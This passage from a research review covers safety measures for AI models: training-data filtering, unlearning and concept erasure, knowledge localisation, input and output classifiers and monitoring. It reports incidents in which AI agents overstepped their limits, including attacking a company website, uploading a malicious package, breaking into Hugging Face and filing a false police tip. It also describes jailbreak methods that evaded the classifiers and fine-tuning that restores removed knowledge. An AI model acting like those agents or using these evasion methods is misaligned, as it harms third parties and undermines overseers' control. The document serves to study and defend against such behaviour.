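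The likely reason is that an image generator learns to match pictures to captions. Unsafe pictures have captions that describe them, so they mainly affect what the model draws when a request resembles those captions, not when someone asks for a bowl of fruit. A developer who tests only everyday requests would therefore see no benefit from filtering, and the overall rate of 16.6% is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users would see an unsafe picture.

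Friedrich and colleagues estimate that filtering removes about 35% of the risk from adversarial prompts compared with the model trained on 5% unsafe data. The reduction is about a fifth compared with the model trained on the original collection. The smaller reduction is probably closer to what a developer could expect, since LlavaGuard flagged only 0.94% of a sample of 1.5 million real web pictures.

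The rate per picture also understates a persistent user's chance of getting an unsafe picture. The team ran 256 of the test prompts through the cleaned model 16 times each. Only 2% of the prompts produced an unsafe picture every time, but another 40% did so at least once, though not every time.

### What remains in a cleaned model

Unsafe pictures that LlavaGuard missed seem to explain little of the remaining 16.6%. When the researchers rebuilt the collection using only pictures that all four classifiers rated safe, discarding another 14.7%, the rate fell only to 13.6%. Even that drop may be partly chance, since the five models trained on the ordinary cleaned collection had average rates between 14.5% and 19.3%. The artificial training pictures do not explain the remainder either, because a model trained on nearly 1.5 million real web pictures, all of which LlavaGuard had passed, had a higher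 rate of 23.1%.

The team also examined the text encoder, the part of an image generator that turns a written request into numbers for the part that draws. Developers usually use an encoder already trained on other data, so cleaning the pictures doesn't change it. When the researchers switched to SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to unlearn unsafe concepts, the rate fell to 9.6%. Ordinary CLIP gave 14.7%, so some of the improvement came from changing the type of encoder.

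SafeCLIP with uncleaned pictures gave 13.0%, better than the standard encoder with cleaned pictures. Choosing a safer encoder may therefore do more than filtering, and the two work better together. The developer has to choose the encoder early because it is difficult to swap after training. Both CLIP encoders also scored lower on an automated measure of which pictures people prefer.

The remaining possible source is the part of the model that draws the pictures. If it has learned from harmless pictures what people, knives and red paint look like, it may be able to draw a stabbing. Friedrich and colleagues inferred this mostly by ruling out other explanations and have not observed the process directly. They tested only one model design, although a version three times as large produced unsafe pictures at nearly the same rates.

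Removing enough material to prevent such combinations can severely limit the harmless pictures a model can make. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers removed all pictures of people from the training data and then could not get the model to draw people, even in harmless scenes.

### Fine-tuning on harmless pictures

Developers commonly fine-tune an image model to make its pictures more attractive. Friedrich's team did this with about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labeled safe. The cleanest model's unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, and the rate for the model trained on the original collection rose to 26.6%. The advantage from filtering therefore shrank from four points to 1.3, a gap that might disappear in another run. The safer encoder, SafeCLIP, kept more of its advantage. After a shorter round of fine-tuning on the same pictures,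 the cleaned model's unsafe rate was 18.6% with SafeCLIP and 24.5% with the standard encoder.

The researchers suspect that fine-tuning made the model better at drawing in general, including drawing unsafe things. A developer who has filtered the data should therefore test the model again after fine-tuning. Greater skill might also help explain why newer models do worse on the same test. Across 17 open-weight image models released between October 2022 and early 2026, the unsafe rate rose by about six points a year.

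### Which kinds of content respond to filtering

The effect of filtering varied widely by type of content. For each type, the table shows its share of the unsafe pictures in the original collection, then the percentage of all the models' generated pictures that contained it.

| Kind of content | Share of unsafe training pictures | Output with 0% unsafe data | Output with 1.2% | Output with 9.6% |
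|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.07% |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.88% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 5.47% | 7.11% |
| Weapons and drugs | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.72% | 3.68% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57% | 0.45% | 1.21% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.60% |

Among the kinds of unsafe pictures the models made, nudity and sexual content varied most closely with the amount of unsafe training data. Weapons and drugs were the largest group in the training data, but removing them made less difference than removing nudity. A developer who can carefully check only some kinds of content should therefore not simply start with the most common.

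Hate and self-harm showed no consistent trend across the seven versions of the training data. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples to learn what nudity looks like, but a scene may be hateful only because of how it combines ordinary things. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation for self-harm is that the original collection had only about 200 flagged pictures of it, so the filter had almost nothing to remove.

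### Stable Diffusion's safety checker and the Grok scandal

Because cleaned models still produce unsafe pictures, developers also use filters after release. Stable Diffusion came with a safety checker, a classifier that looks for sexual content in pictures, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can remove the checker. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) explains that similar filters for written requests usually turn the request into numbers and block it if they are too close to the numbers for any entry on a fixed list of unsafe concepts.

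Companies that host their own models avoid this problem, but they still have to install an adequate filter. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in real photographs. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, put the total number of sexualised images at about 3 million, including some 23,000 of children. It extrapolated the figure for children from 101 cases in a random sample of 20,000 images.

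X restricted the feature after it was in wide use. By 3 January, a post on Grok's account had admitted "lapses in safeguards", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week it stopped users from asking Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website, where Conger and colleagues found that users could still make sexual images in private. In June an investigation found that Grok was still hosting explicit AI-made images, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

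xAI controlled the model, so it could restrict Grok within days, but by then millions of images were public. Cleaner training data might have made Grok worse at drawing nudity. But users supplied the victims' photographs themselves, so checking requests and finished pictures was probably the more important safeguard.

The company seems to have done little safety work beforehand. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and notes that none of X's three annual risk reports to EU regulators assessed Grok. Since 2 December 2026, an EU ban on AI tools that undress people has required providers to have adequate technical safeguards before putting a system on the market (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

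## What can be removed from a model after it has been trained?

A developer who discovers that a finished model contains too much information about dangerous viruses can't fix this by filtering the training data unless they train the model again. Editing the model is much quicker, sometimes taking only minutes. But most edits hide knowledge instead of removing it, and later training can bring it back even when nobody intends it to.

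### What each kind of edit changes

Refusal training changes a model's replies but leaves the underlying ability in place. Jain and colleagues (2023), whom *Deep Ignorance* quotes, describe fine-tuning in general as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that hardly change.

Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself. The developer collects some text that the model should forget and some that it should still handle well. In the simplest version, gradient ascent, the developer reverses ordinary training on the hazardous text, so that the model gets worse at predicting it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters. The model's score on the hazardous biology questions in WMDP-Bio fell from 83.2% to 25.0%, the score expected from guessing. The edit also badly damaged the model's general abilities,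 and its score on the general exam MMLU fell from 82.4% to 28.1%.

Another unlearning method, RMU, changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Training pushes the activations for hazardous text in a random direction and keeps those for ordinary text close to their original values. On Qwen3.5, RMU lowered the hazardous score to 44.1% and left the MMLU score unchanged.

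Circuit breaking also changes activations. O'Brien's team added small sets of trainable weights at six layers of their models. They trained these weights to keep the activations for harmless text nearly the same and to move those for harmful text to right angles with the original ones, which should scramble the model's processing of that text. If nobody altered the models afterwards, circuit breaking worked about as well as data filtering. On questions about hazardous biology, circuit-broken models scored a little lower than filtered models when the researchers showed the answer options, and a little higher when they hid them. Like filtering, circuit breaking did little damage to general knowledge.

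The usual edit for image models is concept erasure, which *VisualErase* (2026) describes as removing a chosen concept from a trained model while preserving its other abilities. Many methods edit the layers that connect the words of a request to visual features, so that a request for a cat no longer produces one. Others retrain the entire image-generating part of the model or edit the text encoder. An edited encoder can sometimes be reused in another model. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) transferred one to Flux, a newer image model.

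### Why the knowledge comes back

Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when O'Brien's team fine-tuned circuit-broken models on ordinary Wikipedia text, though the same text had not undone the effects of filtering. A company that adapts a circuit-broken model to its own business could therefore remove the safeguard without noticing.

Unlearning can be just as fragile. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU, an unlearning method, had suppressed. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Researchers can check for remaining knowledge more directly by retraining an edited model on some of the forgotten facts and asking it about the others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*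 (2026) cites recovery rates above 88% for leading unlearning methods.

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) offers an explanation for why further training can undo unlearning. The team examined how activations in Llama 3.1 8B vary when the model processes hazardous biology text. The strongest patterns corresponded to broad terms like "virus" and "outbreaks" and to very common words like "the", all of which also matter for harmless text. Specialised facts showed up in much weaker patterns. Four standard unlearning methods put 33% to 41% of the weight changes that the team analysed into the 50 strongest patterns, and fine-tuning on hazardous text put 34% there. An attacker's training therefore tends to overwrite the changes made by unlearning. Changing those patterns also disturbs the model's handling of ordinary text, which helps explain unlearning's side effects.

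Harmless training may undo an edit in much the same way. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), researchers erased one of the logical clauses that simple networks had learned. Fine-tuning on unrelated clauses then moved the weights almost straight back along the path of the edit.

Developers can't easily tell which harmless fine-tuning data could restore facts removed from a model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that the facts did not return when edited models were fine-tuned on text about the same people or things in a different format, but did return after fine-tuning on sentences with the same form about different people or things. Earlier experiments had found that text on a related topic could also revive forgotten passages. A company that sells fine-tuning access therefore can't protect an edit just by searching customers' data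 for the forbidden topic.

### Dangerous text in the request

Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous text that a user supplies. To find out how much this matters, O'Brien's team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The team asked for questions that an expert could answer unaided, but that anyone else would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The team then tested models on the questions without the abstract (closed-book) and with it (open-book).

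Filtered and unfiltered models both did well on the open-book test. Circuit-broken models did poorly even though the test supplied the answer, probably because circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes hazardous text as well as its recall.

The two safeguards therefore cover different weaknesses, and the team also tested them together. Filtered models with circuit breaking were harder to manipulate than models with either safeguard alone, both through example questions in the prompt and direct interference with their activations. They did about as well on the other tests. But no defence the team tested withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the relevant text.

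A model that can search the web is in the open-book situation whenever it finds a relevant page, so filtering alone helps mainly where the material is hard to find online. A company that hosts its own model can add circuit breaking, which should help as long as users can't fine-tune the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can do both parts of the combined attack. The experiment used short abstracts and multiple-choice questions, so it is weak evidence about how well circuit breaking would work when an AI agent reads many documents and plans a long project.

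A developer who wants to let vetted researchers use a filtered model connected to a database of hazardous biology would have to keep a separate copy without circuit breaking.

### Concept erasure in image models

An image model that no longer draws a concept on request may have lost the ability to draw it, or may only have learned to avoid drawing it. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these cases apart by using seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

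One of the methods, UCE, edits the connection between words and visual features. Afterwards, ordinary requests produced the erased concept 4.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 71.2% when the researchers used software to search for inputs that might bring the concept back. Another method, STEREO, trains the model against such inputs, and the same search succeeded 6.3% of the time. However, STEREO did more damage to unrelated concepts, which the edited model drew recognisably 52.8% of the time, compared with 75.0% for UCE.

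Even STEREO did not remove the erased concept completely. Lu and colleagues had the original model do the first 10 of the 50 steps in drawing a picture, then gave the unfinished result to the STEREO model, which completed the erased concept 21.2% of the time. A developer who tests an edit in only one way can easily overestimate its effect. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) adds that most evaluations do little to check whether an edited model can still draw things that resemble the erased concept.

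In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied the activations of edited models, using six erasure methods and 13 concepts. They measured how the original model's activations changed when a request named, say, a cat instead of a dog, then added part of that difference to the edited model's activations while it was generating an image. With UCE, this brought back bicycles in every test picture, cats in 76% and nudity in 59%, while random changes of the same size brought back almost nothing. Van Gogh's style returned in only 15% of pictures and Pikachu in none.

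Some of the restored content may have come from the added signal rather than the edited model. The technique also requires the original model, and an attacker who had that would have no reason to repair the edited one. The audit is more useful as a warning to developers that an edit against nudity may be shallow even when it appears to work. It is weaker evidence that edits against styles and characters are deep, because a different signal might have restored those too.

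Harmless fine-tuning can undo the edit, as it can in language models. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), researchers erased cars from a version of Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned it. The model sometimes drew a car when they asked for an airplane, so the user of a fine-tuned model could get an erased concept without asking for it. After the researchers erased ten celebrities, 20 steps of fine-tuning produced a resurgence rate of 12%.

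### Edits that last longer

Sondej and colleagues designed a better method, RepSelect, based on their explanation of why unlearning fails. It shrinks the strongest patterns in the proposed weight changes, so that most of the edit goes into the weaker patterns specific to the hazardous material. Only about 6% of RepSelect's changes fell in the 50 strongest patterns.

Researchers tested RepSelect on three language models with 8 to 16 billion parameters and on five kinds of material, including hazardous biology, hacking and abusive replies. They limited how much each edit could disturb ordinary text, then fine-tuned the edited models on hazardous material related to the test questions. After this fine-tuning, the remaining reduction in the probability of unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times larger with RepSelect than with the best of five older methods. For biology questions on Llama 3.1 8B, the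 average probability per token of the correct answer was 1.7% after the edit and 3.3% after the fine-tuning. MMLU scores stayed within 1% to 2% of the original.

RepSelect worked less well on behaviour. For replies that encourage cruelty to animals, the probability per token rose from 12.8% after the edit to 17.8% after the attack, only about 13% below the unedited model's. Sondej and colleagues note that a 13% reduction per token makes a particular 50-token answer about a thousand times less likely. But the model could express the same idea in many other ways, so the practical protection is probably much smaller.

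The attacks also used only a few hundred short examples, compared with 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. RepSelect is clearly better than older unlearning methods, but it is not yet clear from these results whether it is as durable as filtering.

Other researchers try to make the removed subject harder to relearn. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes an addition to NPO, a standard unlearning method, tested on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. NPO alone reduced accuracy on the hazardous biology questions to 26%, but fine-tuning on 60 examples raised it to 63%. With the addition, the same fine-tuning raised it only to 36%. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) proposes finding the parts of the network that would learn the subject and putting them in a state where training hardly changes them.

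Edits are attractive mainly because they take little time and data. One run of RepSelect takes 5 to 20 minutes and needs only a few hundred examples of what to remove. If the model stays on the developer's servers, it also matters less that an edit may not last, because the developer can test the model and repeat the edit after each update. An edit to an open-weight model has to survive whatever training other people do.

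### Keeping a topic in removable weights

Unlearning is hard partly because ordinary training spreads knowledge of a subject through the whole model. Knowledge localisation avoids this by training the model to store that knowledge in weights set aside for it, which the developer deletes before release.

Cloud and colleagues introduced a training method called gradient routing in 2024. After each batch of text, the training program uses a quantity called the gradient to calculate how to adjust every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments so that text about a chosen subject changes only the weights set aside for it.

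Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Text that is clearly about the subject changes only the set-aside weights. For some of the text clearly about other things, the program switches those weights off, so the model learns to work without them. Everything else, including text that is hard to classify, trains the whole model as usual. After training, the developer sets the set-aside weights to zero.

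Localisation tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. When a filter misses a document about viruses, the whole model learns from it. In a localised model, a missed document mostly changes the set-aside weights, because they already handle that subject, and the knowledge is removed when those weights are deleted. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removing the Spanish. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than one million tokens of it. In their largest model of this kind, with 64 million parameters, less than 2% of the information leaked even when 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Leakage was lower in larger models, although all of these are tiny by commercial standards.

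The team also trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge to the level of an ordinary model took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data, compared with only 50 for a model edited with RMU. Their method needed about 5% to 6% more computation during training to reach the same general ability. Shilov and colleagues expect their models, like those trained on filtered data, to be vulnerable when a request contains dangerous text.

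*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended localisation to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer of the model for every restricted subject. In the main experiment, a model with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The developer can switch each module on or off after training. A hospital could get a version with the virology module but not the cybersecurity one, and the public could get a version with neither. To offer five such versions by filtering the training data, the developer would have to train five models, at five times the cost of one.

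When every document had a correct label, GRAM removed knowledge about as well as filtering. Roland and colleagues then labelled only half of the training data. With filtering, the model could still predict text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, compared with 60% for GRAM. The 60% figure overstates how much knowledge of those subjects remained, because part of it reflects general skill with language, which helps with text on any subject.

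A simpler alternative is to train a model on filtered data and then train a small add-on for each restricted subject. This did as well as GRAM when the labels were complete, but no better than filtering alone when half of them were missing. It also performed less well when several add-ons were active at once.

Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and removal worked better in the larger ones. They have not tested how later safety training affects the separation. Their fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens, so a more determined attacker would probably recover more of what was removed. They acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one.

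Both methods require a new training run. Jin and colleagues adapted the idea to finished models in October 2026. Their method, REX, is for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. REX adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts that hazardous text activates most relative to ordinary text. During further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts and ordinary text changes only the old ones. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU. On Qwen3.5, deletion alone left the hazardous biology score at 62.9%, and adding RMU lowered it to 32.4%.

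Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the edited models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, excluding the life sciences. For one version of REX, they restored the deleted experts during fine-tuning to absorb any hazardous knowledge that returned, then deleted them again.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | Hazardous biology before fine-tuning | Hazardous biology after | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|
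| Unedited | 83.2% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| NPO | 76.4% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| REX, with the experts put back during fine-tuning | 32.4% | 42.8% | 78.7% |
| REX, without them | 32.4% | 63.0% | 79.4% |

RMU lost almost all its effect. REX kept most of its effect when the experts were present during fine-tuning, which suits a developer who wants to finish training a model before publishing it. But people who download the published model don't have the deleted experts, so the last row probably better shows what happens when they fine-tune it. The first REX version also did less well on another model, Intern-S2, where the hazardous score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%.

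REX also removed harmless biology knowledge. After REX, Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on the biology and health subjects in MMLU, compared with 85.8% after RMU alone. On all the other subjects, the difference was one point. A company that wants a model for writing software might accept that loss, but a hospital probably would not. If the developer trusts the hospital, the hospital could use the version with the experts still in place.

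## What do filters and monitoring catch once a model is in use?

A company that hosts its own model can keep protecting it after training by checking requests and answers in real time and reviewing usage later. The best-documented filters are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude models against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic published one version in 2025 and another that is much cheaper to run in January 2026, and offered outsiders money to break both.

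There are no comparable measurements for monitoring. Most public evidence about it comes from companies' descriptions of their own practices and from incidents that became known late.

### How the filters work

An input filter checks a request before the model answers it, and an output filter checks the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one of each, both language models fine-tuned to classify text.

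The team first wrote a "constitution", a set of rules for what the filters should allow and block. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model that hadn't been trained to refuse requests then wrote example requests and answers of both kinds. The team added translated and reworded versions, along with known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. If a new danger appears, the developer can add a rule, generate new examples and retrain the filters without changing the model they guard.

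After every token, the output filter updates a score predicting whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as the model writes it, though they may see the beginning of a harmful one. The filter also depends on the software around it working correctly. In one case, a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer, which made it seem that a tester had beaten the system.

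A third kind of filter, called a probe, uses the guarded model's activations instead of its text. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. They averaged the score over 16 tokens during training so that one odd word would not stop a harmless answer.

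A probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Using a separate 4-billion-parameter model as the filter would take about 8 billion operations per token, some 20,000 times as many.

### What the 2025 filters stopped

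Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons filters on jailbreak attempts kept out of the training data. The model refused over 95% of them with the filters and 14% without. Assuming the filters never undid the model's own refusals, they stopped about 94% of the attempts that would otherwise have got through.

On ordinary traffic to Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in every 260 requests. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

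The same paper also describes more than 3,000 hours of testing by people on an earlier prototype that refused far more requests. The team invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field, and offered up to $15,000 for one. The testers had ten questions about weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's, though some extracted harmful information. The later, more permissive filters might not have done as well against the same people.

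Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need reliable help with most steps of making a weapon. Testing for universal jailbreaks is less reassuring about an expert who needs help with only one step.

### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Further testing revealed two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could get past the input filter by scattering a forbidden question through a long piece of code and telling the model to reassemble it. They could also ask the model to disguise its answer, for example by renaming chemicals as food flavourings. An output filter that checks the answer without the request cannot identify which chemicals the flavourings stand for.

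These tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's performance less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but used 50% more computing than the older filters. The team then reduced the computing needed with a cascade, in which a light check reads everything and passes doubtful cases to a more demanding one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes Google's work on similar filters, traces the idea to a 2001 program by Viola and Jones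 for finding objects in pictures. That program quickly rejected most regions of a picture and ran its slower checks only on the rest.

The first check in a cascade can be oversensitive because a flag leads only to a second check, not a refusal. In the first cascade, a small classifier passed about 10% of traffic to a classifier three times its size. In the final version, a probe checks all traffic and passes on about 5.5%. The system then combines the probe's score with the larger classifier's, weighting them nearly equally. This works well partly because the two tend to make different mistakes.

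The table compares the four systems. A "serious weakness" means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as one from an unguarded model.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older filters | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 100% | 1.87 | 0.073% |
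| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The new system uses much less compute than the older filters, and the drop is easy to verify. The 3.5% is a share of the compute the older filters used, not of the compute used to run the model. If the older filters added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as Sharma and colleagues measured, the new system adds less than 1%.

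The evidence that the newest system is harder to break is weaker. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older filters in 695,000 attempts, and one in the newest system in 198,000. If the newest system were no stronger, they would have found three or four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Experts outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, although the paid testers had found none.

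The paper compares its new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but its own rebuilt version of the older filters had a rate of only 0.073%. By that comparison, most of the drop in refusals came before the new design.

Google's probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, where harmless and harmful requests are harder to tell apart. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of research, reports that known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google tried.

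### If one request in 100,000 is harmful

Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Ten million requests would include 100 harmful ones, and the filter would catch 95 of them. It would also flag about 10,000 harmless requests, so more than 99% of its flags would be mistakes.

A company might accept 10,000 needless refusals in 10 million requests, but it could hardly close 10,000 accounts or report their owners to the police on the same evidence. At five minutes each, checking all 10,000 flags by hand would take about 840 hours, or 21 weeks of full-time work for one person.

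An automated second check can reduce the number of flagged requests that need human review. If it clears 99% of the harmless flags and keeps 95% of the harmful ones, about 100 harmless and 90 harmful requests remain. A person could review those in two days, and nearly half would be harmful. However, the second check would miss five harmful requests that the first had caught. The calculation also assumes that the two checks don't make the same mistakes, so it helps to combine filters that work differently.

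The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the same filter would catch 9,500 harmful requests and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so almost half of its flags would be right without any second check. A flag is therefore much more likely to be right when the company applies the filter to people it already has some reason to suspect.

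### Patterns across conversations and accounts

A user who tries 20 versions of a forbidden request, each with a 5% chance of passing the filter, has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. But the filter would also flag about 19 of the 20, while a harmless user would see about one flag in every thousand requests. The filter checks each request separately, but someone who reviews the whole account can easily tell the two users apart.

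OpenAI combines automated and human review. According to SC Media, a security news site, the company may block an unsafe answer, send the request to a safer or less capable model, or refer the case for enforcement. Reviewers consider how severe the activity is, whether the user has done it before, and what the law requires. OpenAI has closed accounts belonging to hacking groups, some backed by governments.

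Account reviews can also catch a task that someone has split into separate requests. An exchange classifier may detect the task when the pieces appear in one conversation, but not when the user asks for one part on Monday and another in a new chat on Thursday. The company can connect those requests only if it keeps both conversations and compares them. If the user has spread the work over several accounts, investigators must first link the accounts, perhaps through payment details or the timing of requests. A patient attacker who uses separate accounts and asks only ordinary-looking questions may never stand out.

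AI agents can cause the same problem without any malicious user. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model that worked on long tasks inside the company and found gaps in the system that approved its actions. Each step looked acceptable, but together the steps led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused the model's internal use and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. It also turned such incidents into tests for later models.

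Some harm to users builds up slowly. A chatbot may agree with a lonely person's bleak view of life a little more each week without writing a sentence that a filter should block. A monitor that reads the whole history could notice that the person talks to the chatbot for more hours each day, has stopped mentioning friends, or has begun to talk about death. These signs are also common among people who are in no danger, so the base-rate problem applies here too, and the flagged conversations would be very sensitive.

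Monitoring is also the main way to discover misuse that nobody predicted, because a constitution can list only the dangers its writers thought of. If thousands of accounts suddenly make the same strange request, reviewers can investigate before anyone has written a rule about it. They still need a reason to look, though, and unusual activity usually comes from a new product or a joke.

### Reporting an incident and responding to it

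Companies learn of some incidents from their own alerts and of others from users, journalists, outside researchers or the people harmed. They first have to stop the harm, for example by closing an account or pausing a model. Then they have to find out how far the problem spread, tell those affected, and change whichever safeguard failed.

Finding out how far a problem spread can require searching hundreds of millions of records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's search for cases in which its models had reached the open internet during tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. All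 the cases came from tests built by one outside partner. Anthropic notified the people affected.

Stored records allow such searches, but someone first has to know what to search for. The models in these tests also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. A developer that monitors only its customers would have missed these models.

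Incident reports are poor evidence of how common a harm is. They include only cases that somebody noticed, connected to the AI and reported, and the company usually decides which of those to publish. A rise in reports could mean a model has become more dangerous, or that more people know where to complain. Drug regulators have the same problem with reports of side effects.

### A false police tip and the Character.AI lawsuits

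On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned it to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

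A filter for weapons questions would not have been designed to flag this. Agents routinely fill in web forms, and a murder tip can read the same whether it is true or invented. The harm came from sending it to a real police force. Anthropic could have prevented that by giving the model copies of web pages or by requiring a person to approve each submission. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that it had suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

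The case is discouraging for monitoring because the conditions were so favourable. Anthropic was running the model itself, for its own purposes, and no user was trying to hide anything, yet more than two months passed before the police heard about it.

Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, October 2026). Lawsuits are allegations, and it is hard to establish how much a chatbot contributed to a death when the person may have had other troubles. But if the allegations are right, conversations on the company's servers contained warning signs while the children were still alive.

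Anthropic could still warn the police about a false tip after 81 days and change how it ran its tests. But a company that learns of a child's death from a lawsuit can protect only other children. For harms like this, monitoring helps the victim only if it works during the conversations and someone acts on what it finds, for instance by putting the child in touch with a person who can help. A developer who can't do that quickly has more reason to limit the product before release, such as by keeping minors off it.

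### OpenAI's safeguards from training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is the most recent detailed account of how a large developer combines these measures. It followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skill. The company concluded that it could not contain highly capable models just by running them on isolated computers.

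At OpenAI, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). During research, models have no live internet access, and OpenAI tests the barriers by having teams of its own models try to escape. Monitors follow everything that the most capable research models do. If one of these models reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work.

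OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If the system that carries out these orders fails, the output of the most capable models stops too, so the failure does not leave them running unsupervised.

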